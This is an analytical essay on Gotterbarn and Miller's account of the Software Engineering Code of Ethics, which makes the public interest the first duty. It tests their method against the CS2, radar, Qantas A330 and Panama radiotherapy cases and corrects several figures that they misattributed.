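# Donald Gotterbarn and Keith Miller on putting the public first in software decisions

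## What the Software Engineering Code says about the public

The Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice (the Software Engineering Code) sets out the duties of people who specify, build, test and maintain software. Two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, approved it in 1998. Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist at East Tennessee State University, chaired the task force that wrote it. Keith Miller, of the University of Illinois at Springfield, sat on the task force's three-person executive committee with Simon Rogerson.

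Gotterbarn and Miller then spent years showing people how to use the Code. *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum* (2004) works through three cases for the classroom. *The Public Is the Priority* (2009) discusses a fictional military project and real failures in aircraft and radiotherapy software. In 2010 they added advice on spotting ethical risks. Their central claim is that the public good comes first when it conflicts with an employer's wishes, and that engineers can learn to use this ranking to make decisions.

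### How the societies wrote it

In May 1993 the IEEE Computer Society set up a committee to consider how software engineering might become a profession. The ACM endorsed a commission of its own that year, and by January 1994 the two organizations had formed a joint steering committee. The joint committee wanted agreed definitions, a body of knowledge, university curricula and ethical standards, and it assigned the ethical standards to Gotterbarn's task force.

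The steering committee received the first draft in December 1996, according to the chronology in Gotterbarn's *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You* (1999). The third draft appeared in both societies' magazines in November 1997, with a ballot for readers to return. Most clauses won more than 90% approval. This is decent evidence that interested members liked the draft, but weaker evidence about working programmers in general, since people who return a ballot on a code of ethics are probably not typical. After another draft, a formal technical review and a legal review, the ACM approved version 5.2 in November 1998 and the IEEE Computer Society approved it in December.

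Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson (1997) published a draft of the code for comment in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics*. Its first principle concerned the product and its second the public. The final version reverses them, to match the order in which engineers should consider their obligations. A change in the preamble matters at least as much. At the end of the draft's advice on hard cases, engineers were to consider what informed and respected peers would think most ethical, and to depart from it only for profound reasons. The final text replaces that passage with a sentence making the public's health, safety and welfare the primary concern.

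At least one edit weakened the public's position. A clause in the draft forbade engineers to put their own interests, or those of an employer, client or user, ahead of the public's. Its nearest successor, clause 1.02, requires them only to "moderate" those interests with the public good.

The eight principles of the final version are, in brief:

1. Public: act consistently with the public interest.
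2. Client and employer: serve their best interests, within the limits of the public interest.
3. Product: meet the highest professional standards possible.
4. Judgment: keep it honest and independent.
5. Management: lead software projects ethically.
6. Profession: advance its integrity and reputation, again within the limits of the public interest.
7. Colleagues: treat them fairly and support them.
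8. Self: keep learning, and promote ethical practice.

Eighty clauses illustrate these headings. Engineers can work without belonging to a professional society, so, as Gotterbarn conceded, there is no realistic sanction for breaking the clauses. He expected sanctions only once society and legislators came to treat a breach as negligence or malpractice, though some companies had already written the Software Engineering Code into their employment contracts.

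### How the public comes first

Principle 2, unlike principle 1, carries a condition. The version on the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page requires engineers to act "in the best interests of their client and employer, consistent with the public interest". Loyalty to an employer is a real duty, but it extends only as far as the public interest allows, so an engineer who refuses an order that would harm the public has not broken principle 2. Most of the apparent conflict between the two principles disappears when principle 2 is read in full.

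Individual clauses contain the same limit. Clause 2.05 requires engineers to keep confidences only where doing so is consistent with the public interest and the law. Clause 2.09 lets them work against an employer's interest when a higher ethical concern is at stake, provided they inform the employer or another appropriate authority. Clause 6.06 lifts even the duty to obey the law in exceptional circumstances. No clause makes the duty to the public depend on an employer's interest in this way. However, the words "as appropriate" introduce the clauses under seven of the eight principles, including the one on the public, which leaves some room for argument.

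The Software Engineering Code's paramountcy clause, the provision that settles which duty prevails when duties conflict, is the preamble's statement that "concern for the health, safety and welfare of the public is primary". In 2009 Gotterbarn and Miller misattributed a stronger statement to the Code, that the obligation to the public is "the final arbiter in all decisions". That phrase comes from *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, the Communications of the ACM announcement that accompanied the Code in print.

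The slip does little damage, because the 2009 article explains the phrase in a way the actual text supports. An arbiter is needed when parties disagree. Until then, the engineer should serve the company as well as possible, and the priority of the public "constrains what is ethically permissible". On this reading, the public interest limits what engineers may do for an employer, but they need not spend every working hour maximising it. Clause 1.08 fits this reading because it only encourages engineers to volunteer their skills for good causes. An engineer can therefore write payroll software for a furniture company rather than hospital software without breaking any rule.

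To apply the limit, an engineer has to work out where the public interest lies, and for that the preamble offers five questions:

- Whom does the work affect, taken broadly?
- Are the engineer and the engineer's colleagues treating other people with due respect?
- How would the public view the decision if it were reasonably well informed?
- What will the decision do to the people with the least power?
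- Is the act worthy of an ideal software engineer?

The questions deliberately come without weights or a procedure for combining the answers. The preamble includes a warning that the document is not "a simple ethical algorithm that generates ethical decisions", which reflects the biggest dispute of the drafting years. As Gotterbarn tells it, one camp of reviewers trusted good character and wanted a short, inspiring text, while the other wanted rights and duties spelled out. One reviewer even asked for the exact number of tests that would count as adequate. The task force declined to include such technical standards because they would have been out of date almost at once and might have held back better methods. Two conscientious engineers can therefore ask the same five questions about the same project and disagree. Gotterbarn and Miller accept this because they think professional judgement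 remains necessary, and they regard weighing obligations as a skill.

In their 2004 paper, Gotterbarn and Miller remark that "some of the few serious objections" arose from the code's strong position on putting the public good first, but they do not name the objectors or set out their arguments. Gotterbarn's account of the drafting disputes offers hints. Some reviewers wanted to drop the clause on following professional standards because, in their view, getting to market first justified abandoning standards, which is the kind of reasoning the ranking is meant to rule out. Other reviewers had a better complaint. They asked how they could ensure that a project used an appropriate method if they were not the project manager. Ranking the public first does not address this problem, since an engineer may still lack the authority to carry out that duty.

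### Harm without injury: the CS2 system

The public interest here means the health, safety and welfare of everyone whom software affects, including people who neither buy it nor use it. Welfare is the broadest of the three terms. The Code's clauses cover, among other things, privacy, quality of life, the environment, and access for people with disabilities or little money. Gotterbarn and Miller wanted an example in which nobody's life was in immediate danger, so they chose CS2, a computer system that the contractor EDS delivered to the British Child Support Agency in 2003. The Agency collected maintenance from parents who lived apart from their children and passed it on to the parent looking after them.

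Relying on a single news report, Gotterbarn and Miller write that by 2006 the system had built up a backlog of 300,000 cases and more than $5.2 billion in uncollected payments, 60% of which would stay uncollected because of IT failures. They also report that EDS's system lost the records of some 25 million child benefit recipients, overpaid 1.9 million people and underpaid about 700,000.

The National Audit Office, the British government's spending auditor, investigated the programme, and its findings support the claims about the backlog and the size of the debt. *Child Support Agency* (2006) gives a backlog of 267,000 applications under the new rules and 66,000 under the old, with £3.5 billion outstanding. (The National Audit Office (2012), looking back, put the backlog at 282,000.) The 60% figure is also in the 2006 report, but the auditors described that share of the debt as uncollectable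 for reasons such as the parents having got back together, and did not attribute this to the computer.

The 25 million records were child benefit records, and their loss had nothing to do with CS2. In November 2007 the Chancellor of the Exchequer told the House of Commons that two discs holding the records of 25 million individuals had disappeared after the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, sent them out. Statewatch's *Computer records of the personal data of 25 million people goes missing* reproduces the statement. Child benefit is a state payment to families, separate from the maintenance that one parent owes another, and a different department ran it. The discs were not lost by a computer system either. The Independent Police Complaints Commission's *IPCC publishes report into missing HMRC data cds* (2008) blamed "woefully inadequate" data handling at the tax authority's child benefit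 office.

The figures for wrong payments seem to come from a third case. They match the tax authority's 2003–04 results for tax credits, an income support scheme. The Parliamentary Ombudsman counted 1,879,000 overpaid awards, and the magazine Community Care reported 713,000 underpaid households. The mix-up probably arose because EDS processed the child benefit data (Taxation, 2008) and had also been the IT supplier when tax credits went live (National Audit Office, 2004).

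CS2 is still a good example without the borrowed numbers, and arguably a better one. It went live with 14 critical defects. Three years later, IT failures had left some 36,000 cases stuck in the system, and staff were relying on about 600 manual workarounds. The Agency had expected to settle most new cases within six weeks, but they took 34 weeks on average. Some parents on income support may have been losing up to £520 a year. None of this physically injured anyone, but much of it affected families who were already short of money.

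The official record also complicates Gotterbarn and Miller's lesson that a competent engineer recognises when a project is too difficult and tells the customer. Honest warnings from engineers are needed in a case like this, but they can easily fail to be enough. In July 2000, before the contract was signed, outside experts warned the customer that so large a system on so tight a timetable was at the upper end of what was achievable. None of the 40 internal audit reviews gave full assurance. The National Audit Office faulted EDS, but it also faulted the Agency for having too few technical staff to check EDS's work, and the programme board for having no independent member to challenge what EDS told it.

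### Whose interest is the public interest?

Child support also shows how awkward the phrase "the public" can be. Both parents are members of the public, and every pound the Agency collected came from one of them and went to the other or to the state.

Washington and Kuo (2020), in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, make this point about codes of ethics in general. They analysed 15 codes covering data and AI, five from companies and ten from professional associations, and interviewed 30 community organisers. They argue that the codes are written as if everyone shared a single public benefit, and tend to shift from "society" to "customers". Words such as consumer, customer and client occur 122 times in the company codes and 27 times in the associations' codes, even though the latter are slightly longer in total. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that scores how risky an arrested person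 is. A corrections department may buy it in the name of public safety, while low-risk people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may go to jail because it scored them wrongly. Washington and Kuo call this uneven exposure to harm "digital differential vulnerability".

Their sample includes four ACM documents but not the Software Engineering Code, so their criticism has to be checked against the Code itself. The part about customers does not apply to the Code, because Principles 1 and 2 distinguish the public from the client, and clause 1.02 also lists users separately.

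The charge that the Code assumes a single public benefit is harder to answer. The drafters wrote of "the public interest" in the singular throughout, and the third preamble question rests on the assumption that the public would hold one view of a decision if it knew the facts. But the fourth question is about who bears the harm, and an engineer who asks what a decision will do to the least empowered can no longer treat the public as one body. For CS2, asking it would have drawn attention to parents on income support waiting months for a first payment. The drafters included this question two decades before Washington and Kuo wrote, and it is a substantial partial answer to the charge.

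It is only partial because the engineer does all the analysing, and the fourth question does not require anyone to consult the people concerned. Washington and Kuo borrow the sociologist Howard Becker's idea of a hierarchy of credibility, in which people at the bottom know best how a system treats them but have their knowledge dismissed as complaining. CS2, which they do not discuss, illustrates this. By 2006 the Agency had pulled around 19,000 stuck cases out of the system to process by hand, and these were cases in which the customer had made an official complaint. The cases of parents who had not complained stayed stuck. The least empowered were probably over-represented among these parents, and an engineer working from the complaints file would have missed them.

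Washington and Kuo also find that codes are vague about who has the power to act. Some of the codes' advice suits a consultant who can turn work down, but many technologists work inside organisations that control what they do. The Software Engineering Code does somewhat better because principle 5 also binds managers and forbids them to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. But it binds them only as individuals, and with the same lack of sanctions.

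The larger gap is that the fourth question comes with no instruction about what to do with the answer. Suppose a change to the child support software would speed up payments for most families but produce more wrong assessments for a few of the poorest non-resident parents. The five questions would reveal the trade-off, but the rule that the public comes first would not resolve it, because both groups are part of the public. Gotterbarn and Miller's ranking is meant for conflicts between the public and whoever is paying the engineer, so engineers have only their own judgement to settle conflicts within the public.

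## Deciding what to do when an employer's orders endanger the public

Gotterbarn and Miller never number the steps of their method, but they reason through their cases from 2004 and 2009 in much the same way. Put in order, the steps are:

1. Work out whom the software affects.
2. Find the clauses that bear on the case.
3. Serve the employer as far as the public interest allows, and no further.
4. Check how good the evidence of danger is.
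5. Look for an option that protects the public and still serves the employer.
6. Raise the danger inside the company, with managers, an ethics adviser or lawyer, and executives.
7. Go outside the company only if all of that fails.

The last two steps rest on two clauses about violations of the Code. In the IEEE Computer Society's published text, engineers who detect a significant violation should express their concerns to the people involved, unless this is impossible, counterproductive or dangerous (clause 6.12). If it clearly is, they should report the violation to "appropriate authorities" (clause 6.13). Read literally, neither clause covers the most likely outcome, in which managers hear the concerns but change nothing. Clause 1.04 does, because it requires engineers to disclose to appropriate persons or authorities any actual or potential danger that they reasonably believe the software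 poses, whether or not they have already raised it with their managers.

A survey suggests that the sixth step is worth taking but often fails. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, and 38% of those who answered the question said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among respondents who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, a quarter could rarely or never intervene. When asked how often sharing a view with senior colleagues had influenced the product, 27% said rarely or never. The respondents came from an online panel, and their most common complaint was about privacy, so the figures are a poor guide to what happens when lives are at risk.

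### A secret device for misleading radar users

In 2009 Gotterbarn and Miller asked readers to imagine being an engineer at a company that writes software for military and law enforcement agencies. Its most profitable product is a radar that can locate a target behind a wall to within 10 centimetres from up to 100 metres away. The company now wants a device that shifts the target's apparent position by several metres without the radar's user noticing. It could then sell the radar to one customer and the countermeasure to that customer's adversaries. The engineer was lead programmer on the original software and has the skill to build the new device. Citing national security, the company orders the engineer to keep the project secret.

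The people affected include the radar's targets and anyone a misdirected weapon might hit. Concern for them is a reason to tell the public, while loyalty to the employer is a reason to keep quiet. Since the public comes first, the engineer must raise the danger inside the company and, if the company insists on going ahead, report it outside. This is whistle-blowing, which means reporting a danger or violation to people outside the normal chain of command. Gotterbarn and Miller write, "Given these directions, the decision is straightforward," though they add that it will not be easy to make.

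Gotterbarn and Miller are right about the first half of the decision. A lead programmer can tell managers that a secret project could get bystanders killed, because the managers already know about the project. The evidence of danger is also clear, because the device's specified purpose is to make an armed user trust a wrong reading.

Going outside the organization is much less straightforward. Gotterbarn and Miller do not say whether the order to keep quiet has legal force. If the project is classified, disclosing it may be a crime. Clause 6.06 excuses engineers from obeying the law only in exceptional circumstances, and the engineer would have to judge under great pressure whether the circumstances qualified.

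Even without a legal obstacle, a public warning could either protect people or endanger them. If police officers are using the radar at a siege, a warning would let them double-check its readings before aiming at the wrong spot. But if the device is hiding civilians from an attacker who has bought the radar, a warning would lead the attacker to stop trusting the readings. An engineer may not know which customers the company has in mind. Ranking the public above the employer does not settle the matter, because an appeal to national security is also a claim about the public's safety.

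The clauses refer to "appropriate" persons and authorities, which gives the engineer an option besides the two Gotterbarn and Miller describe, informing the public and keeping quiet. A government inspector with the right security clearance could find out who is buying both devices without alerting any attacker. Going to such an inspector is probably the engineer's best option once the executives have refused to listen, provided that one exists and is willing to act. The engineer can also decline to build the device, an option the 2009 discussion omits. Refusing discloses nothing, but a colleague may build it instead.

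### Who has to show what

In the first of the 2004 cases, George Babbage and his superiors disagree about whether there is any danger, whereas nobody in the radar case disputes what the device does. Babbage is the quality control manager for the software that controls an experimental American jet fighter. Early simulations showed that the plane could become unstable and crash under certain conditions. After a patch, the software passed every simulation test. Babbage suspects that the patch treated only the symptoms of a design flaw, and that removing the flaw would take an extensive redesign. His superiors say that the problem is solved and that a redesign would bring costly penalties for delay. Someone has hinted that he will lose his job if he keeps holding up the flight test.

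Asking whom the software affects changes the case because the test pilot is not the only person at risk. The pilot knows the risks and may be quite willing to fly, but the people under the plane haven't agreed to them, and an unstable aircraft may leave its planned route.

Clause 1.03 lets engineers approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe". Babbage has no such belief, so he should not sign. Gotterbarn and Miller conclude that someone must show that the software is safe before it is deployed, and that a doubter does not have to prove it unsafe to stop it.

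Gotterbarn and Miller are also fair to the managers. Babbage does not seem to have offered much evidence, and they think managers who believed there was a serious flaw would be unlikely to approve a flight that would probably end in an expensive crash. This is a little generous, since people facing a deadline and a penalty can underrate a risk without wanting a disaster. Gotterbarn and Miller suggest a short delay for further testing, which would either confirm Babbage's suspicion or convince him that the managers are right.

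More testing is a sensible compromise, but it may not end the argument. The software has already passed all the simulation tests, so new ones will help only if they test for the flaw that Babbage suspects. Gotterbarn and Miller concede that nobody can be entirely sure complex software is safe, and that "safe enough" is a matter of professional judgement. If the results are still ambiguous, Babbage does not sign, because the burden of proof settles that narrow question.

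An engineer who should refuse to approve a system does not necessarily have to go to an outside authority. Clause 1.04 of the Code sets a different standard for disclosure, which is that the engineer reasonably believes there is a danger. An engineer may have too little evidence to approve a system and also too little to justify alarming outsiders. The engineer then probably has to do only two things under the Code, refuse to sign and tell the managers why.

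### If someone else will do the work anyway

Leikessa Jones, a consultant, is designing a database of salaries, performance evaluations and medical records for the employees of ToyTimeInc, a toy company. She offered the client several levels of security, and the client, already facing higher costs than planned, chose the cheapest. Jones now thinks this level is inadequate. She fears that curious employees could easily read the files and that outside hackers could get in. She has explained the risks, but the company's leaders have not changed their minds.

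Gotterbarn and Miller think Jones's mistake was to offer the cheaper security at all. They point out that an engineer designing a bridge does not have to quote a price for shoddy materials. One objection is that leaving the option out would deny the client an informed choice. They reply that she should not pretend an inadequate system is good enough. Jones could respect both concerns by telling the client that cheaper security exists and that she will not build it. Since she has already offered it, she must admit her error, withdraw the option and insist on something better. If the client refuses, she should probably leave the project.

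One objection to Jones leaving is that the client accepted her own proposal in good faith and must now find another consultant. Gotterbarn and Miller agree that this is unfortunate but put protecting the employees' data first. A more troubling objection is that the company will hire someone with fewer scruples. The two reply that Jones is responsible for her own actions, and that the next consultant will face the same responsibilities.

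That is sound as an account of blame, but it doesn't help the employees, whose welfare was the reason for refusing. Their medical records still end up in the same weak database. Two other suggestions in the same analysis would help them more. Jones could build the stronger security and charge only the price of the weaker version, since the mistake was hers, although the loss might fall partly on her own staff. Gotterbarn and Miller also say that if the security is bad enough, her duty to ToyTimeInc's employees takes priority over confidentiality. That would presumably let her warn them, which would put more pressure on the client than a quiet resignation. Nobody seems to have consulted the employees so far, even though clause 3.01 requires engineers to make significant trade-offs available for users and the public to consider.

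In the third 2004 case, a consultant recommends a supplier to a hospital without revealing that he partly owns it. He has clearly broken clause 4.05, on disclosing conflicts of interest, so deciding this case requires no such weighing.

### The cost of going outside

Gotterbarn and Miller admit that the personal consequences for an engineer who blows the whistle "might be catastrophic". They call the history of support for such engineers "not particularly encouraging", but add that some recent cases are more promising. They cite one, the 2007 jury award to Shawn Carpenter, a network security analyst fired by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear research facility.

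In May 2004, while investigating a break-in to Sandia's network, Carpenter found a large cache of stolen documents on a server in South Korea. It included US military information and hundreds of pages about a Mars spacecraft. Carpenter told Vijayan (2007), in an interview for Computerworld, that he tried several times to find a way within Sandia to warn the affected organisations. By his account, a supervisor replied that they cared only about Sandia's computers and forbade him to pass the information on. He took it to the US Army and the FBI, and Sandia fired him in January 2005. Two years later, a jury found that the dismissal violated public policy. It awarded him nearly $4.7 million, almost double what his lawyers had requested, according to TIME (2007).

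Carpenter took steps in much the same order as Gotterbarn and Miller recommend. He also took sensitive information to government bodies that could act on it, which is roughly what the radar engineer would need to do.

His victory still offers little encouragement. He lost his job and, for a time, his security clearance. He told Vijayan that only two of his several hundred former colleagues still spoke to him. The case was also less clear-cut than a textbook example. Sandia maintained that he had overstepped clear boundaries, and FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007) reported that he was fired for "backhacking", or hacking the intruders in return. One large award is also weak evidence of an engineer's chances, because whistle-blowers who lose in court or cannot afford to sue attract much less attention.

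Other whistle-blowers besides Carpenter have won. Proskauer's *Tenth Circuit Affirms 1 Million Jury Award to Whistleblower* describes an appeals court ruling in favour of a worker who suffered retaliation for reporting falsified information used by the US military. The court considered the $1 million award reasonable partly because such falsification could have far-reaching effects. An engineer in the radar case might find that argument useful if the people misled were American forces.

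### Does consulting a code change decisions?

The method is of little use if reading a code doesn't change what engineers decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the ACM Code, the ACM's separate code for all computing professionals. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM Code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 vignettes describing a dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or "unsure".

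The code had no statistically significant effect on responses to any vignette, among students or professionals. This is evidence against a large effect from showing people a code just before they decide. It is weaker evidence that the code has no effect, because the control group was also told that the company valued ethics. The experiment therefore measured only what the code added to that message.

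The groups were also small. On the vignette about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of those who did not, and students showed a similar gap in the same direction. Chance could easily produce such a gap somewhere among 11 vignettes, but a study this small could also miss a real effect of that size.

McNamara and colleagues' result applies only partly to the Software Engineering Code. Handing an engineer that code might have just as little effect. But a vignette with two options leaves no room to look for another, such as more testing for the fighter or better security at the consultant's expense, and Gotterbarn and Miller are most useful in that search. A questionnaire that people fill in alone also can't show whether a code helps an engineer stand up to a manager. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that real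 decisions rarely have only two options and that they measured what people said they would do.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment or run an equivalent test of the Software Engineering Code. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the result to argue that guidelines alone do not change decisions, but adds no new test. According to McNamara and colleagues, several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no significant effect.

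In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue, without relying on experiments, that the values in codes are too general to determine a choice. Most codes include both privacy and transparency, for example, but beyond a certain point a design can increase one only by reducing the other. The right balance for an app that monitors athletes for doping may be wrong for a navigation app for drivers. Because codes contain so many values, an engineer can nearly always find one to justify the cheapest choice, which Gogoll and colleagues call cherry-picking.

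The Software Engineering Code is less open to the charge of cherry-picking than an unranked list of values. The radar engineer cannot use confidentiality as an excuse for silence, because it ranks below the public interest. But privacy and transparency both serve the public, so putting the public first does not decide between them. The radar company could also cherry-pick by appealing to national security.

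Gogoll and colleagues want development teams to deliberate about each product instead of relying on codes. A team would identify the values at stake and examine them from several angles, asking for instance whether the benefits outweigh the costs and what attitudes the software would encourage, and then build its conclusions into the design. Gogoll and colleagues call ethical reflection "a skill rather than a checklist", much as Gotterbarn and Miller do, but Gotterbarn and Miller think practice with a code helps engineers acquire the skill.

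Gotterbarn and Miller also give the engineer a wider responsibility than Gogoll and colleagues do, who leave the question of whether to build a product mainly to management. Gogoll and colleagues do require engineers who think their superiors have overlooked a major ethical issue to check whether they have. In the radar case, though, the managers may have overlooked nothing and simply decided to go ahead, which would leave the engineer to choose only how to falsify the readings. By contrast, Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, hold that an engineer who notices an electrical hazard must point it out even if checking for it is not part of the job. The wider view is more convincing when the order itself endangers people, because the narrower one leaves the question to those who gave the order.

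Neither group has much evidence that practice improves decisions at work. Gotterbarn and Miller report that most of their students became more enthusiastic once they used the Code to solve realistic problems, but enthusiasm in a classroom is weak evidence that they would refuse an employer's order.

A side result of the 2018 experiment offers some indirect support for teaching with cases. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers objected to their managers about software that cheated emissions tests, but the engineers did not go to the authorities. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build such software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. Knowing the story may have made the difference, as McNamara and colleagues suggest. But students who follow such news may be more cautious to begin with, or they may have mainly remembered the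 $30 billion the scandal had cost Volkswagen.

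## Finding dangers to the public while software is being designed

In the radar, fighter and toy company cases, the engineer already sees a danger and has to decide what to do about it. But in the accidents that Gotterbarn and Miller discuss in their 2009 article, nobody gave an unethical order, and nobody seems to have noticed the danger until people got hurt. Engineers had made the important decisions "long before the incident occurred", as Gotterbarn and Miller write about an airliner that dived without warning.

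Gotterbarn and Miller think many software disasters go back to the requirements phase, when a team decides what the software must do, though they don't say how many. They conclude that putting public safety first has to be "ubiquitous", because an engineer who remembers the rule only when a manager asks for something alarming will apply it too late.

### The Qantas dive of 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. One of the three units that supply flight data to the plane's computers had begun sending false values, including some for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. An aircraft stalls if this angle is too steep, so the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

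Gotterbarn and Miller saw a conflict between two requirements. The manufacturer wanted software that would stop pilots from damaging the aircraft, which makes sense as long as the computer's data are correct, but pilots need to be able to take over when the computer is wrong. Gotterbarn and Miller thought the software gave the flight control system instant control when the autopilot cut out, with too little regard for the quality of that system's data.

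Gotterbarn and Miller wrote within months of the accident and relied on news reports that 51 people had been injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau did not publish its final report, *In-flight upset*, until December 2011, more than three years after the dive. According to that report, the dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The figure of 51 matches the 12 people with serious injuries plus another 39 who received hospital treatment.

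The dive also had a more specific cause than a hasty handover, because the flight control computers could act on false readings of the angle of attack. The autopilot had disconnected about two minutes earlier. The computers compared three readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those strayed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless another false spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, when the computers could act on it.

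The engineers had considered bad data and had put the design through peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992, but none of these exposed the gap. The ATSB knew of no other dive from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that the certification rules allowed for an accident of this severity.

The conflict between pilots and computers also mattered less than Gotterbarn and Miller supposed. The command to dive lasted under two seconds, so the pilots had little chance to override it. A quick way to shut out the faulty unit might have prevented the second, milder dive nearly three minutes later. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for this kind of failure and redesigned the algorithm.

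The case still shows that designers have to ask what their software will do when its data are wrong. The ATSB found that the manufacturer had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit could do. But Gotterbarn and Miller present the case as one in which software engineers "fell short", and the evidence for an ethical lapse is weak, because the engineers looked for this kind of danger and missed one form of it.

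Gotterbarn and Miller also thought that Airbus had received a warning in 1994, when an Aeroflot A310 crashed and killed all 75 people on board. The captain had let his children handle the controls, and force on the control wheel disconnected part of the autopilot while the rest stayed engaged. The crash may have held lessons for later software, but it happened too late to influence the original design of the A330's flight controls.

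### The Panama overdoses

In radiotherapy, staff place blocks of shielding in the beam to protect healthy tissue. Physicists at the National Oncology Institute in Panama City used planning software from Multidata, a company in St. Louis, to calculate how long each treatment should last. The program could map the dose for at most four blocks per beam, but one doctor wanted five. In August 2000 the physicists got around the limit by tracing several blocks as if they were one, following the inner edges in a loop and then the outer edges.

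The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team to investigate, and its report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), describes how the team reproduced the error. If the two loops ran in opposite directions, the treatment time was essentially right, but if they ran in the same direction, the program calculated only about half the true dose at a depth of 10 centimetres and so roughly doubled the treatment time. It accepted both versions without a warning and drew the same diagram of the blocks for each.

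Whether a patient received an overdose therefore depended on chance. Cari Borrás, a medical physicist who worked on the investigation, reviewed the patients' charts and counted 56 patients whose physicists had used the shortcut (*Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, 2006). In half the cases the loops ran in the same direction, and those patients received on average 65% more radiation than their doctors had prescribed. The average error for the other half was 6%.

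The physicists routinely checked that they had copied figures correctly from one chart to another, but they did not check whether the treatment times were right. When doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in November, the physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong. They did not discover the error until March 2001.

Gotterbarn and Miller, writing in 2009, attribute 17 deaths to the accident. The IAEA's figure is much lower because its team arrived early, when eight of the 28 overexposed patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. According to Borrás, 21 had died by June 2004, and doctors could attribute 17 of the deaths to radiation. Gotterbarn and Miller's figure was therefore sound but out of date, since the toll had reached 23 by August 2005, with at least 18 deaths from radiation.

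Some of the article's technical details are less reliable. It describes technicians modifying the planning system, but physicists had changed only how they entered data. It also describes a program that validated data entered by some methods but not others. The IAEA mentions no such tests. The missing check probably did not exist yet, because Multidata was still testing one in August 2001. The company told customers so in a letter attached to *Information Notice 2001-08, Supplement 2* (2001), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warning to hospitals.

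These corrections mostly strengthen the case against the design. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, listed three contributing factors: the hospital did not verify its treatment plans, the physicists entered the blocks in an unusual way, and the software misinterpreted them. Gotterbarn and Miller argue that better design could have removed the last two. The IAEA declined to assign responsibility, but it recommended a similar remedy: clear instructions and an on-screen warning whenever a user departs from them.

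The plans were not quite identical, however. The diagram of the blocks looked the same, but the dose map had an unusual shape. Borrás thinks the physicists would have found the problem sooner if they had noticed the shape.

Gotterbarn and Miller believe the developers should have learned from Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed or seriously injured six patients in 1985 and 1986. As in Panama, they write, confusion about data entry led to overdoses. The manufacturer recalled the machines in 1987 and added a hardware safety system to override the software. The hospital in Panama installed its planning system in 1993, the year the computer scientist Nancy Leveson published her investigation of Therac-25, so the original designers may have known only the outline of what happened. The company had more time to learn from it, but FDA examiners found in 2001 that even the latest version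 of the program could make the same error.

Borrás lists a closer precedent, in which a British hospital gave 1,045 patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1990 because its staff had not fully understood or tested their planning system. The accident suggests that hospitals, as well as developers, need to understand and test such systems.

### What a disclaimer can do

Multidata's manual included the disclaimer that "it is the responsibility of the user to validate any RESULTS". Gotterbarn and Miller reply that a disclaimer does not relieve a manufacturer of its responsibilities to the people its system affects. They add that users had to infer from the manual how to enter the blocks. One instruction was to press enter once a block was "nearly finished".

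Their conclusion is easiest to defend from the patients' point of view. A disclaimer is addressed to the hospital, which can at least read it and decide whether to buy the software. The patients bore the risk without seeing the manual or being able to validate anything.

Multidata could fairly object that its advice was good, since a calculation by hand would have exposed a doubled treatment time. The IAEA urged hospitals to make that check. The Panama hospital had no written procedure for testing new methods, and its staff did not ask Multidata about a fifth block. They were also treating 70 to 80 patients a day. A court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison.

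The hospital therefore shared the responsibility, but this doesn't clear the developers. Patients are safer when the hospital and the software each do their own checks. A general disclaimer is also a poor substitute for a specific warning. The physicists could have acted on a warning in the manual that two loops in the same direction would double the treatment time. But Multidata would have had to find the fault to write that warning, and it could then have fixed it.

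The courts never settled the point. A Missouri court dismissed the patients' suit because it belonged in Panama, and a Panamanian court dismissed their suit there because they had sued in two places at once. In 2003 a consent decree stopped Multidata from making and distributing its radiotherapy devices in the United States. The trade magazine MD+DI reported that the company's manufacturing problems went back many years.

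### Four checks to make during development

Gotterbarn and Miller (2010), in *Unmasking Your Software's Ethical Risks*, suggest four checks that engineers can make while they are building a system. The advice is general, but the facts from Panama give some idea of what each check might catch:

1. Look for human values in technical decisions. Accepting any outline the user drew made the program more flexible at the expense of patients' safety. A developer who saw this as a choice between values might have made the program reject outlines that crossed themselves.
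2. Identify the stakeholders, meaning the individuals and groups whom the system is likely to affect. They included patients who would never see the screen and physicists with a heavy workload. Talking to the physicists might have revealed that some doctors wanted a fifth block and that staff would look for a way to enter it.
3. Examine how the system will affect the stakeholders' rights and obligations. Patients had a right to the dose their doctor had prescribed. The physicists had an obligation to check it, and a diagram that looked correct when the calculation was wrong made this harder.
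4. Review the relevant professional standards. After the accident, the FDA found that Multidata had failed to follow proper procedures for controlling its design and investigating complaints. A review against the manufacturing rules should have exposed both failures.

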